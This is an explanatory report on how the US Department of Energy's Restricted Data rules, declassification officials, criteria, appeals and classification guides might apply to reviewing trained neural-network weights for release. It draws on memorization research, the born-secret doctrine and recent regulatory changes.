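# How the US Department of Energy's Declassification System Might Review Neural Network Models

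## Restricted Data, classified matter and model weights explained

The US Department of Energy (DOE) decides which information about nuclear weapons stays secret, a task it inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its reviewers read documents line by line, following written guides. This method is poorly suited to neural networks, the software behind chatbots and many scientific prediction tools, because a network trained on secret reports is a long file of numbers. No public rule explains how DOE would review such a file for release. Whether the existing system could handle such files depends partly on how the law defines a nuclear secret and partly on how a network stores what it learns.

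### The four categories

The US government classifies most of its secrets under an executive order, a directive that the president signs. These secrets are called National Security Information (NSI), and each one becomes classified when an official decides that it needs protection. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and overhauled in 1954, governs nuclear secrets instead.

A federal regulation, 10 CFR Part 1045 (Part 1045), implements the Act's secrecy provisions. It defines the main category, Restricted Data (RD), very broadly as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes information that DOE has declassified, which now covers a good deal. For example, Part 1045 presumes that basic science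 and most civilian reactor technology are unclassified.

Two smaller categories start out as RD. Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, despite its name. DOE and the Defense Department jointly move RD into this category when it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (Department of Defense, 2020) gives weapon yields, deployment locations and stockpile quantities as examples. Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI) concerns other countries' nuclear programs. DOE and the Director of National Intelligence remove it from RD so that intelligence agencies can use it and protect it much as they protect NSI.

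All four categories use the same three levels, which rank the harm a leak could do. Top Secret applies when a leak could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret applies when it could cause serious damage. Confidential is the lowest level, and its threshold for nuclear information is "undue risk to the common defense and security". Level and category are separate, so a document can be Secret RD or Secret NSI, and different rules govern the release of each.

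The categories differ most in how secrecy ends. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives, ISOO (2026), restated in an August notice that NSI records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency holds an approved exemption. RD, FRD and TFNI never expire this way. Part 1045, in the eCFR text, requires "positive action by an authorized person" before matter marked with any of the three becomes unclassified, so a model that contains RD would not become unclassified through age alone.

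### Secret from birth

RD is also secret from the moment it exists because of its subject matter, a principle lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. NSI, by contrast, becomes secret when an official classifies it. The historian Wellerstein (2022) explains in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* that a classifier therefore identifies the RD in a document rather than making the document RD by declaring it so.

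Congress meant this to limit officials as well as give them power. Scientists from the wartime bomb project had feared an agency that could keep expanding the range of information it held secret. The 1946 Act set that range at its maximum and allowed the Atomic Energy Commission only to remove information from it. Officials later read "all data" literally, to include a weapon design that a private citizen worked out at home.

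Nobody knows whether a court would uphold that reading. The government has mostly used the doctrine to encourage voluntary silence. The doctrine's one real test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from unclassified sources. A district judge temporarily blocked publication, but according to Wellerstein, the appeals judges seemed inclined to find the doctrine possibly unconstitutional. The government then found grounds to declare the case moot, so they never ruled.

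Under Part 1045, new information that fits the definition of RD is only presumed to be RD until DOE's Office of Classification makes a determination. For information that private people generate without a government contract, the eCFR text requires a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, followed by a public notice that need not reveal any details. A leak does not automatically remove information from the RD category, so a fact can be available in a library or on a website and still be RD.

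### A fact and the report that states it

Part 1045 distinguishes information (facts, data or knowledge) from the matter that holds or presents it. A paper report, an email, a photograph and a file on a drive are all matter.

Suppose a company keeps its quarterly sales figure secret, and an internal memo quotes the figure. Once the company announces its sales, the figure is no longer secret in any document that mentions it. Somebody still has to read the memo before anyone gives it to a reporter, because it may also discuss a planned layoff. If a reader finds that another memo never mentioned anything secret, the company can release that memo without changing which facts it keeps secret.

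DOE works the same way, and Part 1045 accordingly gives "declassification" two meanings. An authority declassifies information by deciding that it no longer needs protection, and declassifies matter by deciding that it "no longer contains or reveals classified information." The two decisions involve different officials and different tests. A request to release a trained model would normally concern matter. The weapons facts would stay classified, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the model file contains or reveals any of them.

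The definition of matter is broad enough to include a file of model weights, since it covers electronic data and any representation of information "regardless of physical form or characteristics." It is harder to determine whether the file "contains or reveals" classified information, because a reviewer can't settle that by reading it, as they could with a memo.

### What a network's weights are

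A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to each sum. A language model, the type of network behind chatbots, takes in text and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Other networks take in measurements and predict a quantity.

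The weights usually start as random numbers, so the network's first predictions are useless. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far its prediction was from the right answer, and calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error. It adjusts each weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next example. After enough repetitions, the predictions become good. Training produces a final set of weights, and the training documents are not stored alongside them.

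Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of data. A laboratory could take a public model that already handles English and physics and fine-tune it on the laboratory's own reports. This usually changes many or all of the weights slightly, though some methods leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on set. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would show which weights changed and by how much, but the differences would also be just numbers.

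No single weight corresponds to a sentence, because training on one sentence slightly changes a huge number of weights, and each weight is the sum of adjustments from a huge number of sentences. A reviewer therefore cannot remove a bomb's dimensions by deleting one weight, the way they could black out a line in a document.

### What a network can keep

The weights can nevertheless hold enough for the model to repeat passages word for word. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they can hold by training language models on strings of random symbols. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them, and the researchers knew exactly how many bits of information each dataset contained. As they enlarged the datasets, the amount stored rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, in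 small models of up to about 7 million weights.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok? (2026)* reports a similar experiment with randomly labeled data and a different family of small models. The ceiling again grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but at about 0.8 bits per weight. The number of bits per weight evidently depends on the model and the task, so neither figure can be applied to a large commercial model with much confidence.

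These figures are still useful as a rough guide. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion weights, which takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, and estimate its training text at about 7 terabytes. (That looks low for the 15 trillion word fragments they mention.) The text was at least 200 times bigger than the model, so the model cannot be a copy of it. But at 3.6 bits per weight the model could store 3.6 gigabytes, which is more than a million typed pages, and at 0.8 bits it could still store about a quarter of a million. A few thousand pages of weapons reports would fit easily, so a model's small size relative to its training data does not show that it has lost any particular page.

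Storing passages is only part of what a network does. On real text, the same researchers found, models memorize until they run out of room and then rely increasingly on general patterns. To tell the two apart they compare description lengths:

$$\text{memorized}(x) = H(x \mid \text{reference}) - H(x \mid \text{reference and trained model})$$

Here $H$ is the number of bits needed to write down the passage $x$ using whatever appears after the bar. The reference is a model that has learned the general patterns of the data. A reference needs about 40 bits to specify a random twelve-digit serial number if it was not trained on it. If the trained model can predict every digit, it needs almost no bits, so it has memorized about 40 bits. Both models predict the answer to a simple sum well, so the difference is near zero and nothing counts as memorized, even though the trained model can do arithmetic.

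That second kind of knowledge matters a great deal for nuclear secrets. Suppose one report gives a distance, another gives a time, and no report gives the speed. A model that has learned how the three relate can still supply the speed. If the missing quantity were a weapon characteristic, the model's answer could be RD even though the model had memorized nothing about it by this measure. RD depends on what the information is about, not where it came from. A general pattern may itself be the secret when the data behind it come from weapons work. A check for memorized passages would therefore cover only part of DOE's concern.

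Morris and colleagues also warn against reading too much into outputs, because a determined user can get a language model to produce almost any string. An answer that contains a secret number therefore does not prove that the weights stored it. Researchers have to account for this in extraction experiments, which try to recover what a model learned in training.

### A review without lines

A DOE reviewer examining a report determines which parts of it are classified. The eCFR text of Part 1045 is written throughout for documents that can be divided this way. Its markings apply to paragraphs, sentences and phrases. Authorized reviewers identify the portions that must be removed before release, and writers can put the secret portions in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. A weight file has no sentences to mark and no obvious portions to remove.

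Part 1045 has marking rules for flash drives, compact discs and tapes as well as paper, and it requires review of unreviewed output from a classified computer system. Those rules would cover a model's printed answers, but they do not explain how to examine the model itself. The government's recent guidance on artificial intelligence does not explain this either. In a March notice, ISOO (2026) barred agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other unapproved environments. The notice does not address the status of trained weights, and it covers NSI and controlled unclassified information but not RD.

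### Classified training data and public training data

The reviewer's question depends on the model's training data. If a laboratory trains a model on RD, the reviewer must decide whether the weights contain or reveal any of it. Part 1045 requires people to protect unreviewed matter at the highest level and category it might hold, so the model must be protected that way until someone with authority makes the decision.

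Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that even a model trained only on public data could fall under the Atomic Energy Act. They suggest that if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from openly released weights, the model might be born secret, or perhaps only the weights attributable to the secrets. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret. Singling out the attributable weights would be very hard, for the reasons above. It is also doubtful that filtering would make this difference under Part 1045, since a report in a locked safe is still classified matter, and a filter seems more like a safe than a redaction.

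Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that there is much to protect. Khlaaf says in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan* that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a model that never had access to nuclear secrets contains none. This argument is persuasive for facts that only secret experiments could supply, such as a measurement from a weapons test, but weaker for other information. The Department of Defense handbook warns that the internet can be a source of unmarked classified information, so "public" training data may include some RD. Part 1045 also recognizes classification by association, in which unclassified facts become classified when someone combines them in a particular way. The government accused Morland of combining facts in much this way. DOE has at least taken the possibility seriously. Axios's *Anthropic, feds test whether AI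 will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the department's nuclear security agency had been testing a commercial model for dangerous nuclear answers since that April.

As written, Part 1045 requires anyone who generates matter that potentially contains RD to obtain a government review before releasing it publicly, with no exception for AI companies. Whether DOE could enforce this requirement against a company with no access to classified data is as unsettled as it was in 1979. DOE would first have to establish that the company's model contained RD, whereas a laboratory that trained a model on weapons reports has to show that its model no longer contains any.

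## Who may declassify Restricted Data, and by what test

A laboratory that trained a model on weapons reports could, in principle, wait for DOE to declassify the facts in them. Once the facts were public, it would matter much less which of them the model's weights retained. DOE declassifies nuclear information under a test in the Atomic Energy Act and a procedure in Part 1045. The official who makes that decision is different from the one who reviews documents.

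### The "undue risk" test

Section 142 of the Act directs the Atomic Energy Commission to determine "from time to time" which RD it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and then to declassify that data. The U.S. Code's *Control of Information* still names the Commission here, although DOE inherited the power. The same section requires a continuous review of RD and of the classification guides, the approved lists of what is and isn't secret. DOE is therefore supposed to look for information it can release, without waiting for requests. Part 1045 also requires DOE to review each guide covering nuclear secrets at least once every five years and declassify whatever no longer meets the standard for classification.

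The word "undue" allows for some risk. The 1946 Act was stricter. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information*, it allowed publication only "without adversely affecting the common defense and security", so on a literal reading any harm was a reason for secrecy. Congress changed the wording in 1954 but did not define how much risk is undue. Section 141 of the 1954 Act gives a reason for accepting some risk. Under that section, the government should permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because progress and public understanding depend on a free exchange of ideas and criticism.

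Section 142 uses "unreasonable risk" instead of "undue risk" for information mainly about the military use of weapons. Part 1045 uses "undue risk" for both this and other information, so DOE apparently sees no practical difference between the two terms.

### The officials who decide

Under the eCFR text of Part 1045, the head of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security (EHSS) has the power to declassify existing Restricted Data (RD). The Director of the Office of Classification, who reports to the head of EHSS, determines whether new information is RD, sets its level, issues the guides, and delegates authority to declassify matter.

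If a weapons laboratory measures a quantity for the first time, the Director of the Office of Classification can decide that the result is not RD. If the same figure has been RD since 1962, the Director of EHSS must decide whether to declassify it, even if it now seems harmless. The regulation defines the Director of EHSS to include anyone to whom the Director's duties are delegated, so someone else may sign a particular declassification.

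| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| New government information is RD | Director, Office of Classification |
| Private information, produced without a government contract, is RD | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy |
| Existing RD no longer needs protection | Director of EHSS |
| FRD, or RD mainly about military use, no longer needs protection | Director of EHSS and the Defense Department, jointly |
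| RD becomes FRD, or FRD returns to RD | Director of EHSS and the Defense Department, jointly |
| RD about a foreign program becomes TFNI, or TFNI returns to RD | Director of EHSS and the Director of National Intelligence, jointly |
| TFNI no longer needs protection | Director of EHSS |
| A document or file no longer contains or reveals classified information | Authorized people in DOE (or the Defense Department, for FRD), and others with delegated authority |

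The Defense Department has an equal say over FRD, and if the two departments disagree about publishing it, the President decides under section 142. The section now gives the President no other role in declassification. In 1992 Congress added a clause that let the President publish RD about the US stockpile if former Soviet states agreed to do the same, but it removed the clause in 1994.

FRD includes weapon design information as well as deployments and stockpile numbers. In 2010, DOE classification official Andrew Weston-Dawkes told an advisory board that it included "some of the most sensitive design information", such as how weapons are armed and how their designers prevent unauthorized use. Secrecy News' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* reported that DOE had moved this information out of RD to meet the needs of the Defense Department and the intelligence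 agencies, and could not legally move it back. A 2013 amendment to section 142 allows DOE and the Defense Department to jointly return weapon design information to RD.

The Director of National Intelligence shares the decision to move information into or out of TFNI, but not the decision to declassify it. DOE has a good reason to keep that power. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) explains that a fact about another country's weapons may be the same as an American secret, so releasing one would release the other. Likewise, once DOE declassifies the comparable US information, the foreign information is no longer TFNI.

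Neither the Secretary nor the Deputy Secretary can delegate the decision to classify privately generated information. Part 1045 gives no reason for this restriction, but it may exist because the power is unusual in applying to people who never agreed to keep a secret.

### The offices since 2025

DOE reorganized in November 2025 but left this arrangement in place. The Department of Energy (2025) listed EHSS among the offices reporting directly to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. The Director of EHSS had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, rather than to an under secretary, since at least 2023, when the Department of Energy noted the change in a rule that updated official titles. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) found no significant change to the offices aligned with the Secretary, and a chart that the Department of Energy (2026) updated on August 3 still shows EHSS as a separate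 office.

The officials have changed more than the structure. Edith Chalk was Director of the Office of Classification in early 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security* (2025). The *EHSS Organizational Chart* (2026) showed the post vacant in January. The April edition listed Adam Davis, who also ran the office's technical guidance branch, as acting Director. The head of EHSS, Stephanie Martin, was also acting. Part 1045 does not reserve any of these powers for permanent appointees, but acting officials may be reluctant to settle a new question such as the status of model weights.

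### Reasons officials may not use

Before classifying new information, the Director of the Office of Classification must make sure the reason is not a forbidden one. Nobody may classify nuclear information, or keep it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. Officials also may not choose an improper classification level to limit who sees the information. Misclassifying information knowingly, willfully or negligently can bring penalties ranging from a reprimand to criminal prosecution.

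Most of these rules depend on an official's motives, which outsiders can rarely check. One depends instead on the subject of the information, and bars officials from withholding information "bearing solely on" the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety. The word "solely" makes this rule much narrower. A record of workers' radiation doses would qualify, but probably not if it also revealed how the plant made a weapon component.

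### Presumptions

Part 1045 then gives the Director a starting point, by listing six areas of information that are generally RD and fourteen that are generally unclassified. Several entries pair up:

| Presumed RD | Presumed unclassified |
|---|---|
| Detailed designs and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives, including retired ones | The fact that weapons use safety features such as insensitive high explosives |
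| Properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful only for weapons work | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys at standard temperature and pressure |
| Details of the critical steps in producing nuclear material | General descriptions of production processes and how they work |
| Yields and capabilities of specific weapons | The time, place and yield range of US nuclear tests |
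| Features of military reactors that civilian power reactors don't share | Civilian power reactors, apart from uranium enrichment technology |

In most of these pairs, both columns cover roughly the same subject but differ in the amount of detail, so the topic alone does not determine whether a sentence is secret. An official can also depart from a presumption, since "generally" in Part 1045 allows exceptions.

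Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Until 2018 the regulation required DOE to justify exceptions to the presumptions and to publish an annual report. The 2018 revision dropped both requirements. DOE reasoned that officials would justify any exception anyway when they applied the criteria, and that it had received only one request for the annual report since 1997. The revision also removed the provision for an outside Openness Advisory Panel, which had ceased to exist in 2006. The panel and the report both came from the openness reforms of the 1990s.

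### Seven criteria and a rule about doubt

The Director then considers seven criteria, and the Director of EHSS uses the same seven when deciding whether to declassify existing RD. Four of them concern harm:

- whether publication would help someone develop countermeasures or otherwise jeopardize a US weapon
- whether it would significantly help potential adversaries to develop or improve nuclear weapons, produce material for them, or make other military use of nuclear energy
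- whether it would help terrorists to build a weapon, produce nuclear material or use such material in an attack
- whether it would damage US foreign relations

Two of the factors DOE considers concern the benefits of release. Release might serve the public welfare, including public discussion, education and economic growth. It might also make government programs cheaper to run or more acceptable to the public.

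The remaining criterion is whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to knowledgeable observers, that keeping it classified would make people doubt the whole classification system. This criterion doesn't depend on the benefit or harm of release, so even quite dangerous information could meet it and be favored for release.

Part 1045 does not weight the criteria, so an official could reasonably let one serious proliferation risk outweigh everything else. But if there is "significant doubt" about the need to classify new information, the Director of the Office of Classification may not classify it.

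As written, this rule covers only the initial decision to classify. An official reviewing information that is already classified applies the same seven criteria, but Part 1045 does not explicitly require release in cases of doubt. The rule also applies to information, not matter. Unreviewed matter stays protected, so uncertainty about what a model's weights contain would count against release.

Suppose a weapons laboratory measured in the 1970s how a common metal behaves under very high pressure, and planetary scientists now want the figures to study planets' cores. They could argue that the presumption for explosion conditions doesn't apply, because the measurements are useful for more than weapons. They could also cite the scientific benefit and perhaps similar measurements in foreign journals. DOE might reply that the figures would help another country check its weapon simulations. If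 the measurements were new, significant doubt about the need to classify them would be enough to keep them unclassified, but because they are already RD, the Director of EHSS could have that doubt and still keep them secret.

### Proposals, challenges and appeals

Anyone can ask DOE to declassify nuclear information. Under federal regulations, they need only send a written proposal describing the information to the Director of DOE's Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. Giving a reason is optional. People with access to Restricted Data must send their proposals by secure means. DOE coordinates proposals about Formerly Restricted Data with the Defense Department.

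Proposals are easier for insiders to make, since a member of the public may have to describe information they have never seen. The provision on proposals sets no deadline for a decision and offers no appeal. A proposal goes to the official with the power to declassify, so this procedure has no higher official to hear an appeal.

Employees and contractors with access to RD can also file a formal challenge, and under Part 1045 they are expected to if they think something is wrongly classified. The agency that receives the challenge must respond within 60 days. An employee who is dissatisfied with the response, or who has had none after 180 days, can appeal to the Director of the Office of Classification and then to the Director of EHSS. Employees can also write directly to the Office of Classification at any time. Other agencies can generally decide only whether a classifier applied the existing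 guidance correctly, so a challenge to the guidance itself goes to the Office of Classification. The regulation forbids retribution for either kind of challenge.

Most outsiders begin with a particular document. They can request it under the Freedom of Information Act or through mandatory declassification review, in which an agency reviews a specific classified record on request. DOE reviewers check the document line by line against current guides, and the Director of the Office of Classification is responsible for withholding any RD. A requester who used mandatory review then has 60 days to appeal to the Director of EHSS.

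When DOE handles an appeal, it must also consider whether the withheld information is a candidate for declassification. If it is, DOE has to start a declassification proposal and tell the requester that more information may become available. A dispute about one document can therefore change the classification of a fact in every document that contains it. However, DOE does not accept mandatory review requests for matter containing RD on weapons engineering, blueprints or design unless the matter also contains NSI. This rule might exclude a request for a model trained on such material.

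If DOE denies a request for National Security Information (NSI), the requester can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel has no authority over Restricted Data (RD) because its powers come from the executive order, not the Atomic Energy Act. If a document contains both NSI and RD, DOE deletes the RD before sending the rest to the panel.

The Director of EHSS makes the final decision in mandatory review of Restricted Data, except for naval reactor information, which has a separate appeal official. The office that makes the original decision also reports to the Director. This arrangement leaves decisions to people who know the subject, but it gives a requester no independent reviewer within the executive branch.

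### Leaks and the "no comment" rule

A leak does not by itself declassify RD, but if the disclosure is "sufficiently authoritative or credible", the Director of EHSS must examine whether to declassify the information. The Director could still decide against it, since wide knowledge is only one of the seven criteria. Keeping widely reported information classified makes some sense, because readers may not know which of several published figures is right.

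DOE tries to preserve that uncertainty. Under Part 1045, people with access to RD must not confirm or expand on the classification or technical accuracy of apparent nuclear secrets in the open literature. Denials would be risky too, because if officials denied every false report and stayed silent about the true ones, readers could infer from silence that a report was true.

The rule affects anyone who builds documents or datasets from public sources. A person with access to RD who copies a suspicious passage from a website into a report must have the report reviewed, even though the website remains online. The rule would also make it hard for a cleared scientist to tell an AI company whether its model's answers about weapons were correct.

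### The December 2025 law on document reviews

Congress has added a separate safeguard against releasing RD by accident. The provision, dated December 18, 2025, is now section 6231 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Review of certain documents before declassification and release*. Before anyone releases or declassifies a DOE document containing NSI, the Secretary of Energy must ensure that it has been reviewed for RD. The Secretary also may not carry out automatic declassification of NSI if this could release documents containing RD.

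The requirement for review comes from a 1996 law, which Congress repealed and restated in December 2025, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2018) already had the same requirement in the same words, so the new section number is not a response to AI.

The statute's wording may still affect AI models. DOE replaced "document" with the broader term "matter" throughout Part 1045 in 2018, but the statute still uses "document", and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as one. The statute also applies only to documents containing NSI, so it would not cover a model that contained only RD. DOE would have to rely on Part 1045 to require a review of that model.

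### The attempt to give Part 1045 an expiry date

Part 1045 may become temporary. In April 2025 President Trump ordered DOE and other agencies to add expiry dates to regulations issued under various energy laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. DOE's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on May 29, was to take effect on July 13. It covered 28 parts of DOE's regulations, most of which would have expired after a year unless DOE extended them.

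The Department of Energy set a five-year period for seven parts, including Part 1045, explaining that they affect its ability to protect its personnel, facilities, materials and information. It could have extended the period repeatedly, by up to five years each time.

DOE issued this as a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes that an agency expects to be uncontroversial. A group of State Attorneys General filed *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled "Zero-Based Regulating"* (2026) on June 29, the last day for comments. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) summarizes the objections, including one commenter's complaint that DOE had barely explained why the regulations should expire and that they could lapse even if DOE never held the promised comment periods. DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it would have taken effect.

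The withdrawal left in place a companion proposal, which the Department of Energy (2026) had published on the same day with identical provisions, including the five-year limit for Part 1045. When Foley & Lardner reported the withdrawal, the proposal was still pending and DOE had announced no timetable for a final rule. (The law firm's list of affected regulations omits Part 1045 because it covers only those with a one-year limit.) The eCFR text current to July 9 contains no expiry clause.

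If DOE adopts the proposal and later lets Part 1045 lapse, RD will remain secret under the Act, and section 142 will still allow DOE to release what it can without undue risk. But the regulation's seven criteria, forbidden reasons and rule about doubt will no longer bind anyone, and requesters will lose its appeal procedures. A lapse would also be hard to reconcile with section 142, which requires regulations for returning FRD and TFNI to RD, because Part 1045 currently provides them.

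## How classifiers use guides to review a document

Trained reviewers look for classified information in a report by comparing the report with classification guides, which list specific pieces of information and whether each one is classified. They have to recognize a classified fact even if the author has reworded it or drawn it as a graph. DOE calls this work derivative classification because the reviewers apply decisions that the Office of Classification has already made and may not make new ones.

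### What a guide looks like

DOE has released its *Joint DOE/DoD Topical Classification Guide for Nuclear Assembly Systems* (1997) with almost all of the content deleted, but the layout is still visible. Each of the nine chapters opens with a general discussion, the reasons for classification and some broad guidance. It then lists topics, which are numbered entries that each describe a piece of information and give its classification.

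This invented extract uses only information that Part 1045 presumes to be unclassified:

| Topic | Information | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | Types of waste from a weapon production plant | U |
| 302 | Presence of a named material at a specified DOE site | U |
| 303 | General description of how a nuclear material production process works | U |

"U" means unclassified, but unclassified information isn't necessarily public, because other controls may still apply to it. For classified information, the last column would give a level and a category, such as "SRD" for Secret Restricted Data. Some topics list more than one level. "U-TS" means that the information could be at any level from unclassified to Top Secret, and "U/TS" means that it is one or the other. Subtopics or notes then explain when each level applies. One unredacted note in the released guide reads "Classify the same as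 the information revealed", so the classifier has to work out what a reader could learn.

The weapon guides have three tiers. A policy guide sets the broad outline, topical guides like the 1997 one add detail, and local guides cover individual components, sites or programs. A classifier may need more than one guide to review a single report. The classification can also depend on whether the report names a particular weapon or discusses weapons in general.

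A precise list of secrets can give some of them away, so a guide may itself be classified. The 1997 guide was classified as Secret RD. Even when a guide is unclassified, agencies must limit it to people who need it for their work. *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018) explains that only classifiers there may possess guides, because interpreting the topics often requires difficult judgments. Other staff can use extracts that contain the general reasons for classification.

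The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review Final Report* (2022) gives the latest public count of guides. DOE had 128, five more than when the review began. Eighty-eight of them contained a total of 3,374 NSI topics. The full number of topics must be higher, because the review covered only information classified by executive order and so did not count RD topics.

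The guides also overlap. DOE links each topic to others that cover the same or similar information, so staff can update them all when a decision changes. If a decision can't wait for the next edition of a guide, DOE issues a bulletin, which is a short guide on a narrow subject. Every guide is in a machine-readable format, but in 2022 DOE had no electronic tool for marking documents.

### Who classifies and who declassifies

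The U.S. Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014), usually called DOE Order 475.2B, sets out who does what inside the department. DOE's catalog entry for the order, Nelson-Burns's *DOE O 475.2B, Identifying Classified Information* (2014), lists it as current, but the order predates the 2018 revision of Part 1045 and cites section numbers that no longer exist.

Most of the work falls to three kinds of official. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, makes its own appointments:

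| Official | Main powers | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative classifier | Decides whether a document is classified, and can raise its level or category | The local classification officer, or the Office of Classification or NNSA at headquarters |
| Derivative declassifier | Declassifies documents, lowers their classification, and marks what to remove from a redacted copy | The Director of the Office of Classification, or NNSA's classification officer |
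| Classification officer | Runs a site's program, appoints and trains its classifiers, and reviews documents for public release | The Director of the Office of Classification, or NNSA's classification officer |

One person can be both a classifier and a declassifier, but each role requires its own appointment. A site can appoint its own classifiers, while headquarters appoints every declassifier. The order doesn't include a reason for this difference, but a likely one is that DOE can correct an unnecessary secrecy marking later and can't recover a secret it has published.

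Each classifier's written appointment lists the subjects they may review, such as gas centrifuges or safeguards and security, and whose documents they may review. A classifier with authority over only centrifuge reports can't classify a weapon design report, even if the answer seems obvious. Sinkula also advises classifiers to decline documents within their authorized subjects if they lack the expertise to review them. At Los Alamos, classifiers are almost always senior employees with a background in physical science or engineering.

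Training is also specific to the subject. At headquarters, a candidate takes a one-day course and an exam, followed by a practical test for each subject they want to cover. For each sentence, paragraph or multiple-choice question on a practical test, the candidate must give the classification and cite the guide topic that supports it. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a classifier must pass more than 30 of these tests, covering nearly 50 guides, to qualify across a broad range of subjects. Classifiers and declassifiers must recertify every two years and retake the practical tests every four.

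In 2022 headquarters, including NNSA, had 534 certified classifiers and 180 declassifiers. Some people may be counted in both figures. The laboratories and other sites have their own classifiers and declassifiers.

Officials do not face penalties for mistakes if they acted within their authority and interpreted the guides reasonably, but classifying without authority can lead to a security infraction. Misclassification includes marking a report too high, such as Secret when it should be Confidential, as well as too low.

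### From a draft to a classified report

Suppose an engineer at a weapons laboratory is writing a history of waste handling at a closed production plant. Most of it describes the types of waste and how workers stored them, but one paragraph contains figures from which a reader could calculate a production rate that is still classified.

The engineer must treat the draft as a working paper from the start. Under the eCFR text of Part 1045, the engineer must date it, write "Draft" or "Working Paper" on the cover, and mark every page with the highest level and category that the contents might have. The engineer doesn't have to be a classifier to do this. Like any unreviewed matter, the draft must also be protected as its markings require.

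A classifier must review the draft when the engineer sends it outside the group that is producing it, files it permanently, or keeps it for more than 180 days after the last change. The group can include colleagues at other sites. A report that the engineer revises every few months could therefore remain a working paper for years.

Sources differ on whether every report needs a review. UCOR's *all materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a page by a DOE contractor, interprets the order as covering everything in a subject that has a guide, even if the information is unclassified. But the U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012) allows employees to skip the review of a document that isn't for public release if earlier reviews or training have made them sure it is unclassified. That brochure explains the previous version of the order, but under the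 current version too, a document that isn't for public release needs a classifier's review only if it "potentially contains classified information". The engineer's report needs a review under either interpretation.

The classifier first checks that the subject is within their authority and that the report contains no information belonging to another agency, which might need a different guide. Then they read the report with the DOE guides at hand, looking for statements that are the same "in substance" as a classified topic. Rewording a secret therefore does not make it unclassified. Sinkula recommends asking how the information is used, what a reader could infer from it, and whether it could combine with other unclassified facts to reveal a secret. If two topics fit equally well but have different classification levels, the classifier uses the stricter level until the classification office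 decides.

Classifiers can sometimes use an existing report in place of a guide, if its author marked the classification of each paragraph. DOE classifiers need their classification officer's permission to do this for RD. Under Part 1045, they can use such a report to classify a new document or raise its level, but not to lower the level.

In this case the classifier finds a topic on production rates and classifies the report. The report is classified at the highest level and the highest category anywhere in it, even if they come from different paragraphs. For example, a report with one paragraph of Secret NSI and another of Confidential RD becomes Secret RD, although it contains no Secret RD. The front page must show the classification, a warning that the report contains RD, the classifier's name or identifier, and the guide the classifier relied on, so that a later reader can check the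 decision against the same guide.

The front page doesn't show which paragraph contains the secret, but authors can show this by putting a short code, such as "U" or "SRD", beside each title, paragraph or other section. This is called portion marking. Documents that contain only NSI or TFNI must have these codes. For documents containing RD or FRD, Part 1045 requires a code only on the title and lets each agency decide about the rest. The 1997 guide instructs classifiers not to portion-mark these documents unless an agreement with another agency requires it, so whoever later reviews the engineer's report for release may have to find the secret paragraph again.

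Printed output from a classified computer system also needs review. If staff have verified that a program produces consistent output, the U.S. Department of Energy lets the classification officer decide once how to classify everything the program prints from a given set of fields. Adding or changing a field requires a new review. This approach would suit a program that prints the same inventory table every month better than one that writes free text.

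### Preparing the report for release

If the laboratory wants to publish the history, a specially authorized person must decide what to remove. Part 1045 lets the original classifier remove marked portions only to make a version for internal use. The authorized person must base the decision on guides, and may not rely on the markings in another report.

The order requires two people who know the subject to review a document that contains RD before DOE declassifies it in full or produces a redacted version. The first reviewer can be a classifier or a declassifier, but the second must be a declassifier. The two reviews can be more than a year apart. The cover of the released 1997 guide dates the first review to November 2019 and the second to June 2021.

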